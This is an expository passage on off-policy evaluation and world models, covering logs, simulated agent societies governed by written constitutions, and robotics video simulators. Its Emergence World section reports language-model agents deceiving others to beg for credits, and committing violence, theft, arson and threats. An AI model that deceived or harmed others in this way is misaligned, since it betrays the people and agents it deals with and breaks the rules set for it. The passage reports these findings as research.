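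### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the situations and actions that the new rule would produce. If an action is missing altogether, importance sampling leaves its outcomes out of the total. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, give the size of the resulting bias as the average of

Σ new(a|x) f(x, a), taken over the actions a that the old rule never took in situation x.

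Suppose "act" was the only rule ever in force, and the new rule is "ask first". Every record then has a weight of zero, so importance sampling estimates a loss of 0 per task, when the real loss is 2.4. The missing action makes the new rule look as if it causes no loss, though it would make the rule look worthless if outcomes were measured as rewards. The doubly robust estimator returns the model's 1.1 with no correction. One can estimate from the log that about 2% of tasks are destructive, since the assistant carried them out, but the log contains no information about q, the probability that a user catches one.

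Now suppose the old rule asked first in 100 of 1,000 tasks, chosen at random. About two of the 100 would be expected to be destructive. With two, the estimate of q can only be 0, 50% or 100%, and the corresponding losses are 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0. "Ask first" could therefore look much worse than "act", equal to it or much better. If users caught one of the two, a standard 95% confidence interval for q would run from about 1% to 99%. There is also a 13% chance that none of the 100 tasks was destructive, in which case q could not be estimated.

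Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a lower limit on the standard error of importance sampling when coverage is thin. If a fraction α of the new rule's cases falls in some region, and a fraction β of the log does, the standard error is at least

σα / √(βn),

where σ is the smallest random spread of outcomes in that region. For destructive tasks where the assistant asks, α is 0.02 and β is 0.002. With real users catching 30%, σ is about 46, and the limit for 1,000 tasks is 0.65. The real difference between the two rules is only 0.4. Reducing the limit to half that difference would take about 10,500 tasks.

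Coverage is harder for language models because each action is a whole response, and the number of possible responses is enormous. The old rule's probabilities can also be a problem, because estimating them from additional data can introduce misspecification (*OTROPE*, 2026).

Landesberg and Narayan compared 13 estimators on 4,961 user prompts. They evaluated five language-model policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful, and treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. Stabilising the importance weights raised the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative) from under 1% of the log to over 80%. Importance sampling still ordered only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about what guessing would achieve. The weights were now more even, but for policies that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of logged responses resembled what the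 new policy would typically write. Because the computed probabilities were unreliable, the raw weights gave an effective sample size of only 26% even for a copy of the logged policy, where it should have been 100%.

In the same comparison, the direct method ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly and the doubly robust estimator 94.1%. The direct method had an advantage over estimates from logs alone because Landesberg and Narayan generated fresh responses from each new policy and scored them with a cheap judge model, which they had calibrated against a small set of GPT-5 scores. This works for a single response to a stored prompt, but it doesn't show how a user would have replied, and the consequences of "ask first" depend on that reply.

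Landesberg and Narayan found no advantage for the doubly robust estimator over the other two, although they had expected one. They concluded that the weighted correction adds noise instead of information when coverage is poor. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019), one of the first broad comparisons of these methods, had noted that people often assume doubly robust methods do better.

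A fitted world model can produce estimates for situations where it has little data, but they may be wrong. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, describe a self-driving car that accelerates near the start of its route and brakes near the destination. A model fitted to its trips could associate braking with large gains in position. It might predict those trips well but fail for a rule that brakes early. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes to evaluate language-model agents by fitting a world model to logs and simulating the new agent inside it. This method doesn't need importance weights, but its accuracy depends on how the model extrapolates.

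Natsubori and colleagues suggest using records from similar settings, such as other hospitals that may have tried a treatment the target hospital has not. A developer could likewise use logs from another product in which the assistant does ask. The method corrects for differences in who the users are and how often each action occurs, but its bias disappears only if the outcome model makes the same errors in both settings.

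### Hidden confounding

Even a log with good coverage is misleading if the old rule, or the people operating it, acted on information that the log doesn't record. Suppose half of all users are careful and catch 70% of destructive steps, and the other half are hurried and catch 10%. The average q is 40%, so "ask first" would lose 2.2 per task, compared with 2.0 for "act". The operators know which users are careful, and they turn on "ask first" for 90% of the careful users and 10% of the hurried ones without recording why.

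In the tasks where the assistant asked, 90% of the users are careful, so the observed catch rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64%. This gives an estimated loss of 1.72, which wrongly ranks "ask first" above "act". A larger log would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. The doubly robust estimator also fails, because both its parts rely on the same incomplete record. Its model is fitted to the 64% catch rate, and its weights assume a 50% probability of asking for every user, when the real probability was 90% for careful users and 10% for the rest. If the log recorded which users were careful, the developer could use those two probabilities and recover the correct loss of 2.2.

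Rawat's engine example shows the same error entering a world model. An unrecorded quality grade affects both how fast an engine wears and how likely the operator is to keep it. Keeping an engine regardless of its grade leads to wear with probability 0.5, but the figure is 0.6 among the engines that operators chose to keep. A simulation fitted to the log gives the new rule a value of 4.75, when the correct value is 5.34. Recording the grade and adjusting for it brings the estimate to 5.36.

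This problem arises on a large scale when people choose which language model to use. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries highly. The ratings partly reflect who chose the model. They prove that a small experiment that assigns models at random, together with outputs from rerunning each model on stored prompts, is enough to find each model's value. The log is then useful only for reducing random error. Their proof covers single responses. Its key assumption fails in a longer exchange, because the user's unrecorded traits influence later messages and hence what the model writes. Without an experiment, a developer can still calculate bounds on each model's value that allow for a limited amount of confounding.

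When the old rule chooses actions at random, its data are free of hidden confounding. Rawat recounts an analysis by Liao and colleagues of HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app that encouraged inactive adults to walk. At each of five times a day for 42 days, the app randomly decided whether to send a suggestion, with a known probability of 0.6 of sending one. The analysis used records from 37 people to estimate the long-run value of rules that the app had never followed. It estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would yield about 55 more steps per decision than sending none, on an average of 248. But the 95% interval for this difference, on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, ran from −0.016 to 0.402 and so included zero. The interval for the difference between that rule and always sending a suggestion also included zero. Data from 37 people were too few to settle the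 ranking of the rules.

### Drift

A log covers a past period, but the developer wants to know how a rule will perform later. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) write in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that most existing estimators calculate how well a rule would have performed in the past and assume it will perform equally well in the future. This is valid only if users, tasks and outcomes stay the same. Their example is music listeners, whose preferences differ between weekdays and weekends and between seasons.

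In the ask-or-act example, a modest change can reverse the verdict. Suppose users catch 95% of destructive steps and the log is large enough to establish this. With 2% of tasks destructive, "ask first" loses 1.1 and "act" loses 2.0. If an update to the assistant then halves that share to 1%, "act" loses 1.0 and "ask first" loses 1.05, because the interruption alone loses as much as all the accidents it could prevent. The verdict is now out of date even though the estimate of q was correct. Users may also change their habits in response to the rule itself.

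A log can help predict the effects of changes that repeat. Shimizu and colleagues estimate a rule's value on a future date from past records that share a feature with that date, such as earlier Saturdays for a Saturday in December, and use a fitted model for whatever else has changed. The remaining bias is the difference between the actual change in outcomes between the matched dates and the change the model predicts. The method needs some records with the matching feature, so it can't be used this way for a new version of the assistant, which has no earlier records.

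A simpler alternative, which Shimizu and colleagues attribute to Chandak and colleagues, estimates the rule's value separately for each past period and extends the trend. When changes are frequent, each period has few records, so the separate estimates are noisy, and a trend fitted to them may not continue.

### What logs and simulations can each show

Logs contain the behaviour of real users, including behaviour that nobody thought to simulate, such as approving every request automatically. For actions that the log covers well, with recorded probabilities and stable conditions, the error shrinks as records accumulate, unlike the error from a misspecified simulation.

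A developer can also use a log to detect errors in a world model before deploying a new rule, by simulating the old rule and comparing the result with what happened. If "act" loses 1.0 per task in simulation but the average loss in the log is 2.0, the simulation probably contains too few destructive tasks. A simulated loss of 2.0 would be some evidence that the rate of destructive tasks is right, but it would not test q, because "act" never consults the user.

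Simulation can cover actions that no system has yet taken, accidents too rare to appear in a log, and tasks so long that the weights become useless. It can also show which unknown quantity the verdict depends on, such as q in the ask-or-act example. We could not learn from a log of "act" that the two rules tie at q = 0.5, because the tie depends on what happens when the assistant asks.

Once the developer knows that the answer depends on q, a small randomised trial can measure q. Jin and Syrgkanis compared the value of randomised and confounded records in a test with 20 language models summarising news articles. They scored each method by how far the model it recommended fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised records, the shortfall was 0.0170 using those records alone and 0.0128 using the best method that added 2,000 confounded records. With 200 randomised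 records alone, the shortfall was 0.0121, slightly better than any method that used the confounded records.

A trial of "ask first" would need more tasks than that, because only destructive tasks provide evidence about q, and they make up 2% of the total, or about four in 200. The developer can improve on this by having the assistant ask more often when a task looks risky. Importance sampling can correct for the uneven selection, as long as the log records the probability of asking in each case.

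## Rule sets scored in simulated societies

A developer who wants rules for a group of AI agents may have no logs to learn from, because no group has yet worked under those rules. Several research teams have instead written rules in plain language, given them to language-model agents in a small simulated society, and scored the results. They often call such a rule set a constitution. The world model consists of the program that runs the society and the language models that play its members, and an error in either can change the rules' score.

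### A constitution evolved on a grid

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) searched for the best constitution for six agents on a 6 × 6 grid. All six ran on GPT-OSS-120B and were split into two teams of three. One team had to collect 150 units of wood, and the other 120 units of stone and 30 gems. An agent could see only the squares around it and took one action per turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing, attacking, stealing or sending a message. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminated the agent that had deposited the least, so at most two were left after 40 turns.

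A stability score rates each run:

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C, or 0 if this is negative.

P is productivity, the completed share of the two projects. V is the share of agents that survive. C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. Since V cannot exceed one third, the highest possible score is 0.6.

A language model rewrote the rules over 30 rounds, using the scores and action logs of earlier versions. Each candidate constitution got only two simulated runs. The best one scored 0.577 during the search and averaged 0.556 over ten runs, including the two from the search, so the eight new runs averaged about 0.55. The optimizer's curse predicts a small drop like this.

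| Constitution | Stability score | Productivity | Share of actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Sabotage and hoarding | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The first requires an agent carrying a needed resource to deposit it immediately. The sixth allows a broadcast only when the agent finds a square with at least two needed units. Under "helpful, harmless, honest", agents carrying wood often announced that they had it instead of depositing it.

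The comparison with Claude's constitution is uneven because the search had the stability score for every candidate. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes the game without giving that score. The search's outcome also depended on luck. Three searches that used a single population of candidates ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and the lowest got stuck on rules that made agents talk constantly.

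### Why little communication worked best

Kumar and colleagues explain the result by predictability. If every agent follows the same ordered rules, a teammate can infer what it will do next without a message. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on several features of the grid:

- A message uses up the agent's whole turn, so every broadcast costs a move, a gather or a deposit.
- Each agent can see its team's progress, so it knows which resource is most needed without asking.
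- All the agents run on the same model and follow the same constitution.
- No task needs two agents at once.

The agents' limited view has the opposite effect. An agent sees at most nine of the 36 squares, so its teammates may know where resources are when it does not. Kumar and colleagues note that this makes communication valuable. The evolved rules keep some of that value by allowing broadcasts about rich squares, but most other messages were apparently not worth losing a turn to send.

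A team of office assistants might differ on every point in the list. They could run on different companies' models, be unable to see how far the others have got, and give up almost nothing to send a message. The experiment did not vary any of these features, so its finding that agents should rarely talk is established only for this grid. The evolved rules stayed ahead of "helpful, harmless, honest" in all 27 combinations of score weights that Kumar and colleagues tried, but those trials did not test whether the result depends on the simulation's dynamics.

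In a later experiment, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) changed the first feature. *Internal vs. External* describes a similar grid in which an agent could send a message and take a physical action in the same turn. The evolved constitution they list for it has the same seven rules, and it scored 0.458, against 0.257 for agents with no constitution. The rules can therefore help even when sending a message doesn't take the place of physical work. But nobody tested the constitution without its limit on broadcasts, so the limit may have contributed little.

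The published description of the first grid also seems incomplete. With six agents for ten turns, then five, four and three for ten turns each, the society has at most 180 actions. In the description, an agent gathers one unit per turn, yet a productivity of 91% requires about 273 of the 300 units. The program must differ from the text in some way, so an outsider could not rebuild this world model from the paper and check which assumptions the verdict depends on.

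### Changing the multiplier

Niranjani and colleagues tested whether agents do better with rules found by an outside search or rules they write themselves. They compared three conditions, with ten runs of each. In the first, agents had no constitution. In the second, they started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a majority vote to pass. In the third, agents were given a constitution that a search had evolved beforehand, and they could not change it.

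The most informative of their three settings is a public goods game with six players and 40 rounds. The poorest player is eliminated every ten rounds. Each round, a player receives 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and splits it equally among the surviving players. A player can also pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else.

With m = 1.5 and six players, a contributed token produces 1.5 tokens for the group but returns only 0.25 to the player who gave it. Each player gains by keeping the token, although the group gains if everyone contributes. With m = 0.75, a contributed token produces 0.75 for the group, so contributing makes the group poorer too.

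The search ran at m = 1.5 and produced three rules: players should contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend 1 token to punish someone who gave less, and announce that they will contribute fully. Niranjani and colleagues then applied these rules unchanged at two lower multipliers. The table gives the average stability score in each condition and, in brackets, the average wealth gained per player per round. The wealth figures are converted from the productivity values in their appendix.

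| Multiplier | Evolved rules | Rules the agents wrote | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.470 (11.1) | 0.380 (8.4) | 0.332 (7.1) |
| 1.0 | 0.475 (7.5) | 0.465 (7.3) | 0.422 (6.5) |
| 0.75 | 0.477 (5.7) | 0.536 (6.6) | 0.513 (6.3) |

The evolved rules rank first at 1.5 and last at 0.75. Their score barely changes, while the scores of the alternatives rise. The other groups' scores rose even though, as the bracketed figures show, those groups got poorer as the game got worse.

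The scores rise because the productivity measure changes with the multiplier. It divides average wealth by what each player would earn if everyone contributed everything, which is 15 tokens per round at m = 1.5 and 7.5 at m = 0.75. Full contribution therefore has the same productivity at every multiplier. That productivity is 0.75 instead of 1, apparently because the average includes the eliminated players, and the six players together play only 180 of a possible 240 player-rounds. Full contribution is still the benchmark at m = 0.75, although players would be richer if they kept all their tokens. The ranking reverses on either measure, but the stability score doesn't show that wealth under the evolved rules roughly halved.

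The middle row, where m = 1.0, has a different explanation. Contributing neither creates nor destroys tokens at this setting, so every group should average 7.5, but groups without rules averaged 6.5. Punishment is the only thing in the game that destroys tokens, so these players must have punished one another. The appendix lists conflict as zero in all these runs, but the scores without rules are about 0.005 lower than zero conflict would give, which fits a modest amount of punishment. The evolved rules seem to score higher at 1.0 because players who all contribute 10 tokens have no reason to punish anyone.

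If wealth varies linearly between the measured points, the evolved rules produce less wealth than the agents' own rules when the multiplier is below about 0.96, and less than having no rules when it is below about 0.85. The ranking changes at these values, as it does at a catch rate of 0.5 in the ask-or-act example. A developer who was sure that the real multiplier was above 1 could ignore the reversal.

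We can read this as a world-model error, because the search simulated a multiplier of 1.5 and the rules were then tested at 0.75. This is our interpretation, since Niranjani and colleagues describe a change in incentives and both worlds are simulations. The comparison also favours the agents' own rules, because the agents could see the current multiplier, whereas the search had only used 1.5. A new search at 0.75 would probably have dropped the rule to contribute everything.

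The agents' own rules also contained a world-model error. In 29 of 30 runs across the three settings, the agents adopted penalties that someone else would have to apply, such as automatic deductions from players who gave too little. The simulation had no mechanism for applying these penalties, so the rules worked only if agents chose to comply. The same rules might do better in an organisation that enforced them. No group proposed that players pay to punish each other, which was the only form of enforcement the game offered.

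The results also depended on the game. When agents traded goods with private values, average scores ranged only from 0.419 to 0.438, and no difference between conditions was statistically significant.

### One constitution with different models

The other part of the world model is the language model that plays the agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) kept the society fixed and changed this model. The simulation ran for 15 days, with ten agents in a town that had over 40 locations and 120 tools. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could vote on new laws, but also punch each other, steal credits and burn buildings.

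Every town started with the same five-article constitution, which covered amendments, civic participation, contribution, identity and the economy. The bans on violence, theft and arson were in the agents' instructions and tool descriptions. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four models.

| Model playing the agents | Survivors out of 10 | Violence | Verified deceptions |
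|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | extreme | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | medium | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | extreme | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | low | 0 |

Whether the constitution passes depends on both the model and the requirement. It passes with Claude and Gemini if everyone must survive, but only with Claude if there must be no crime. Yet the Claude town had the most verified deceptions. In most of them, agents begged for credits by claiming to have none when records showed they had some. The count excludes 11 false claims that agents made as part of declared experiments. The GPT-5-mini town had no verified deceptions, but its agents cast no votes, barely coordinated and all died.

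Testing a model only among copies of itself can also mislead. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in an all-Grok town, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04%. That increase consists of three actions by one Claude agent, which threatened and robbed the agent that had burned down its home. Grok's rate may have fallen partly because of the jobs its agents held, since the three Grok agents in the mixed town filled only three of the ten.

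The agents' instructions probably encouraged some of the conflict. They listed punching as one way to gain influence, while noting that violence was a crime. They also told the town's "conflict mediator" to create productive conflict, including by physical confrontation. Agents with neither these instructions nor a tool for arson would probably commit crimes at different rates.

These figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had the same general outcome but different numbers. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a rebuild of the town with Grok agents and reports large variation between runs with identical rules. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance. The models were low-cost versions, and newer or larger ones may behave differently.

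### A mechanism tested on real people

All these experiments compare one simulation with another, so they can show that a verdict depends on an assumption, such as the multiplier or the model that plays the agents. Determining which assumption holds where a developer will use the rules requires observations from that place.

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) collected observations of this kind by designing a rule with simulated players and then trying it on people. Four players played an investment game for ten rounds. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players chose how much to invest in a common fund, which grew by a factor of 1.6, and a payout rule divided the proceeds.

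The team first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier versions of the game. These virtual players also voted as people did, mainly according to how much they received relative to their starting coins. A learning algorithm then searched for the payout rule that would win the most virtual votes. New participants played for real money under this rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

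| Rival payout rule | Votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins invested | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins invested | 54.5% |

The simulation had also predicted that the third rule would be the hardest rival to beat. It was the strongest in a tournament among virtual players, and it was also the closest rival when people played. When starting coins were most unequal, the AI-designed rule got 47.4% against it, which does not reliably favor either rule.

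Koster and colleagues then tested how much the model of the players mattered. They designed a second payout rule the same way, but used virtual players that adjusted their investments to earn more instead of imitating people. Among 736 new participants, 57.2% preferred the first rule, which was designed with the imitating players. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, the second rule paid out mostly to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped investing, which left less for everyone, including the three the rule was meant to favour.

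When all four players started with equal coins, the two rules did about equally well, with 47.9% voting for the one based on imitation. The second model's error was about how people respond to unequal treatment, so it did little harm when players started equal. The exact error formula predicts this pattern, since an error counts only in situations that the rule produces.

The participants played the same game that the simulation copied, so their votes are good evidence about the simulated players but not about economies outside the game. If real investments grew by a different factor, or if people could see and talk to each other, they might prefer a different rule.

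### When a rule changes the behaviour it depends on

Koster and colleagues' first experiment shows why a model fitted under one rule can fail under another. When everyone received an equal share of the fund, investments fell over the ten rounds, because players could benefit from what others invested without investing themselves. When players were paid in proportion to their own investment, investments rose. A model fitted only to the equal-shares games might have learned that people invest less as a game goes on. It would then have been wrong about the second rule, however many equal-shares games it was fitted to.

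The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data partly reflect how people responded to the policy in force at the time. For example, higher inflation had often come with lower unemployment. But if a government kept inflation high to exploit this pattern, workers and firms could come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, which would eliminate the benefit for employment.

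Lucas's remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what they can afford, and to derive their behaviour from that. Koster and colleagues' second design used a model of this kind, with simulated players who sought earnings, and the payout rule based on it lost the vote. The remedy works only if the model correctly describes what people want and how they learn.

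Virtual players trained to imitate people may be wrong about situations those people never faced. While searching for a rule, Koster and colleagues' algorithm tried payouts that no human participant had seen, so the virtual players had to extrapolate. The researchers therefore tested early versions of the AI-designed rule on new participants, added the results to the training data, and improved the virtual players before searching again.

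In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues called a related problem in machine learning "performative prediction". A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. Let D(r) be how people behave once they are used to rule r. A developer wants to know the loss from rule r when people behave according to D(r), but a world model fitted under an old rule s gives the loss from r when people behave according to D(s).

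The ask-or-act example, again with invented numbers, shows what can follow. Suppose the assistant asks for approval on a random share s of tasks. Users who know that questions are rare read them carefully, but users who know that the assistant asks about everything start to approve without reading. Their catch rate is

q = 0.8 − 0.4s.

As before, an interruption adds 1 to the loss, and acting without asking loses 2.0 per task on average. The average loss is therefore 2 + s(1 − 2q).

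The developer starts by asking on a random 10% of tasks, so the log has no hidden confounding, and measures a catch rate of 76%. The model treats that rate as fixed and predicts that asking every time would lose 1.48 per task, much better than 2.0. The developer adopts that rule, but users get used to being asked, the catch rate falls to 40%, and the real loss is 2.2 per task.

The developer refits the model with the new catch rate. In the refitted model, asking scores worse than acting, so the assistant goes back to asking on 10% of tasks, the minimum the developer keeps for measurement. Users start reading carefully again, the catch rate returns to 76%, and asking every time again scores best in the model. The developer could repeat this cycle forever, even if every measurement is accurate.

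The best share is 37.5%, with a loss of about 1.89. A developer who started there would still move away from it, because the measured catch rate of 65% makes asking every time look better, with a loss of 1.7. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting settles if people respond weakly enough to changes in the rule and the loss curves strongly enough around its minimum. But neither cycling nor settling guarantees the best rule. At a share of 75%, for example, users catch half of the destructive steps and the model gives the developer no reason to change the share, but the loss is 2.0, the same as never asking.

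To find the best share, the developer has to model how the catch rate responds to the rule. A trial could measure this if it gave different groups of users different shares of questions and ran long enough for users to get used to them. Two groups would be enough if the response were a straight line, and a third would help to check that it was.

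## Learned world models compared with real outcomes

Robotics is a good field for checking simulated verdicts, because a laboratory can run the same robot policy in a world model and on a real machine. The policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", into movements of a robot arm. It is a rule in the mathematical sense, though nobody could state it in a sentence. Roboticists want to simulate trials because real ones are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work.

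### How a video world model tests a policy

A video world model is a neural network that generates the next frames of a video from the frames so far and a robot's next action. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used one to test policies. The policy receives real photographs of a starting scene from three cameras, along with an instruction, and chooses a movement. The world model generates what the cameras would show after that movement. The policy takes these frames as its new camera images and chooses again. After 30 seconds of simulated time, GPT-4o, a model that can read both images and text, scores frames sampled from the video on a scale from 0 to 5.

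Because each generated frame affects the next action, small errors can build up. If the world model draws a cup a few centimetres from where it should be, the policy reaches for the wrong place, and the next frames continue from that mistaken reach.

The world model has to follow the robot's actions, or every policy would produce much the same video. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of feeding the actions into one video model and measured how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. The model scored 0.158 with no action input, 0.162 when the actions entered through a side channel of the network, and 0.353 when they entered as image maps lined up with the video frames.

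Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, found that a text description of the task could also make the generated video follow the words instead of the robot's movements. If the description says to lift a cup, for example, the video might show the cup rising whatever the gripper does. They therefore gave their model, HF-WM, the same fixed sentence for every robot clip.

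Realistic video is not enough to show that a world model predicts outcomes correctly. Ma and colleagues collected 324,000 generated segments from entries to a public competition and chained them into full runs of 20 to 30 segments. People scored each run from 0 to 3, mainly by whether it ended the same way as the real one. Models with steadier backgrounds tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.45), since a still video has a perfectly steady background but doesn't respond to any action. Measures of visual fidelity predicted the human score well, with an average correlation of 0.78, partly because the score included a point for good-looking video.

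### Agreement with real trials

Jeon and colleagues trained their world model on DROID, a large set of recordings from one type of robot arm. They used it to simulate 4,186 runs by eight policies and compared the policies' average scores with those on RoboArena, a public leaderboard of policies tested on real arms of the same type. The correlation was 0.989, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. The whole test took about 100 hours on a single high-end chip.

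The correlation depends on how the judge scores the videos. The 0–5 scale gives credit for partial progress, so a policy still earns points for what it did before the world model broke down, for example because an object dissolved when the gripper touched it. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation fell from 0.989 to 0.901. With a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 0.944 with partial credit and 0.876 without. They compared these scoring methods on the same eight policies, so if the results influenced their choice of method, the optimizer's curse would make 0.989 slightly too high.

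They also edited the starting photographs to place the robot in a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and six other unusual settings, and again found a high correlation (0.970) between simulated and real scores. The real scores still came from the ordinary leaderboard, so the test shows that new scenery barely changed the simulated ranking, but not whether a real mine tunnel would change the real one.

Tu and colleagues tested HF-WM on six policies from the same leaderboard, using the same 90 sessions for each. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.41 percentage points. The only error in the simulated ranking was a tie between two policies whose real totals differed by one success.

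This test was easier in one respect, because HF-WM replayed the actions that each policy had taken on the real robot. The policies never received the generated frames as input, so errors in the video could not affect their actions. The recorded actions also reflect what really happened. A policy that misses an object on the real robot may reach for it again, and the recording then includes the second attempt. A developer could not use this procedure for a policy that has never run on a real robot.

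In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let the policies respond to the generated frames. They built 18 policies of deliberately varied quality and gave each one 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.877. Chance could explain much of the gap between this and 1. If the policies' true success rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect world model would be expected to reach only about 0.91 with so few trials.

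### A high correlation and a wrong pass mark

Correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, but not which line. Calibration is stricter. It requires, for example, that policies that succeed 60% of the time in simulation also succeed 60% of the time in reality. In the invented example below, the simulated success rate is always 30 percentage points plus 0.7 times the real rate.

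| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Really reaches 50%? | Reaches 50% in simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 44% | no | no |
| B | 30% | 51% | no | yes |
| C | 40% | 58% | no | yes |
| D | 50% | 65% | yes | yes |
| E | 60% | 72% | yes | yes |
| F | 70% | 79% | yes | yes |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking is perfect, so a developer who wanted the best policy would choose correctly, but one with a pass mark of 50% would approve policy B, which fails 70% of the time.

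RoboWorld has an error of this kind. When Jeon and colleagues scored about 100 videos by hand, the judge's scores averaged about one point higher than theirs. It sometimes scored a video as a success when nothing in the scene had moved. Adding one point to every policy's average would leave the correlation at 0.989, but a policy whose correct average was 2.2 out of 5 would then pass a threshold of 3. A developer with some real trials could estimate the line relating simulated scores to real ones and use it to correct the error, provided that new policies fall on the same line.

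### What six or eight policies establish

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the correlations, calculated with the standard formula for small samples. The formula treats the policies as a random sample, which they were not, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

| World model and score | Policies | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld, 0–5 score | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
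| RoboWorld, success rate | 8 | 0.901 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| HF-WM, success rate | 6 | 0.983 | 0.84 to 0.998 |
| PlayWorld, success rate | 18 | 0.877 | 0.69 to 0.95 |

The thousands of generated runs do little to narrow these intervals, because each policy is only one data point. The policies in the RoboWorld and HF-WM tests also came from the same leaderboard, and at least one seems to appear in both, so the two tests together are weaker evidence than 14 separate policies would be.

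The correlation between simulated and real success rates also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose a world model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is about 0.989. If the policies are close rivals and their real success rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.71. A developer comparing two wordings of a rule is probably closer to the second case, so a correlation from a leaderboard of very unequal policies would overstate how well the world model can compare the wordings.

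The real trials have sampling error too. If a policy succeeds in half of 90 sessions, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so its long-run rate could plausibly be 10 points higher or lower. HF-WM's average error of 2.41 points measures how closely it matched those particular sessions, and its error against the long-run rates could be larger.

### Imagined success

The most common serious error in these models is to show a task succeeding when it would have failed. For example, the gripper closes beside a cup, and the cup rises anyway. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, measured how often this happens. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks, such as handing a block from one gripper to the other, in 240 runs overall. Two world models, the earlier Ctrl-World and their own DreamTrue, then generated videos from the recorded actions. People who did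 not know which model had made each video judged whether it showed the task succeeding. The "real" outcomes came from a conventional physics simulator, so the test measures how closely the learned models match that simulator, not a physical robot.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate, in points | 12.9 | 7.1 |
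| Average overrating, in points | 5.4 | 0.4 |

Ctrl-World overrated weak policies the most. The line that best fits its results is

simulated success = 0.087 + 0.919 × real success.

A policy that never succeeds would score about 9% on this line, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score about 82%. Strong policies gain less because they have fewer failures that imagined successes could replace. With a pass mark of 20%, a policy that really succeeds 12.3% of the time would pass.

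A world model that wrongly simulates some kinds of failure as success can also reverse a ranking, because it favours policies that fail in those ways. In a hypothetical case, policy A succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise reaches for the right object but misses it, while policy B succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise picks up the wrong object. If the world model turns 30% of missed grasps into successes and gets everything else right, A scores 65% and B still scores 60%.

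Li and colleagues trace the problem to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations and cover missed grasps poorly. Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by having a robot play with objects for hours without supervision, using a language model to generate things to try. The play included many slips, collisions and missed grasps. They then compared training on six hours of this play with training on six hours of human demonstrations. The visual difference between generated and real video was almost the same for successful actions (0.082 with play and 0.084 with demonstrations), but for missed grasps it was lower with play (0.066) than with demonstrations (0.080).

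DreamTrue's remedy needs no new recordings. Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that the robot might miss, and had the world model generate videos of the results. No real videos of these movements exist for comparison, but people can spot errors such as a floating object. The researchers trained a scoring model on thousands of these human judgments and used its scores to train the world model further. In a test with 160 altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48.1% to 6.25%.

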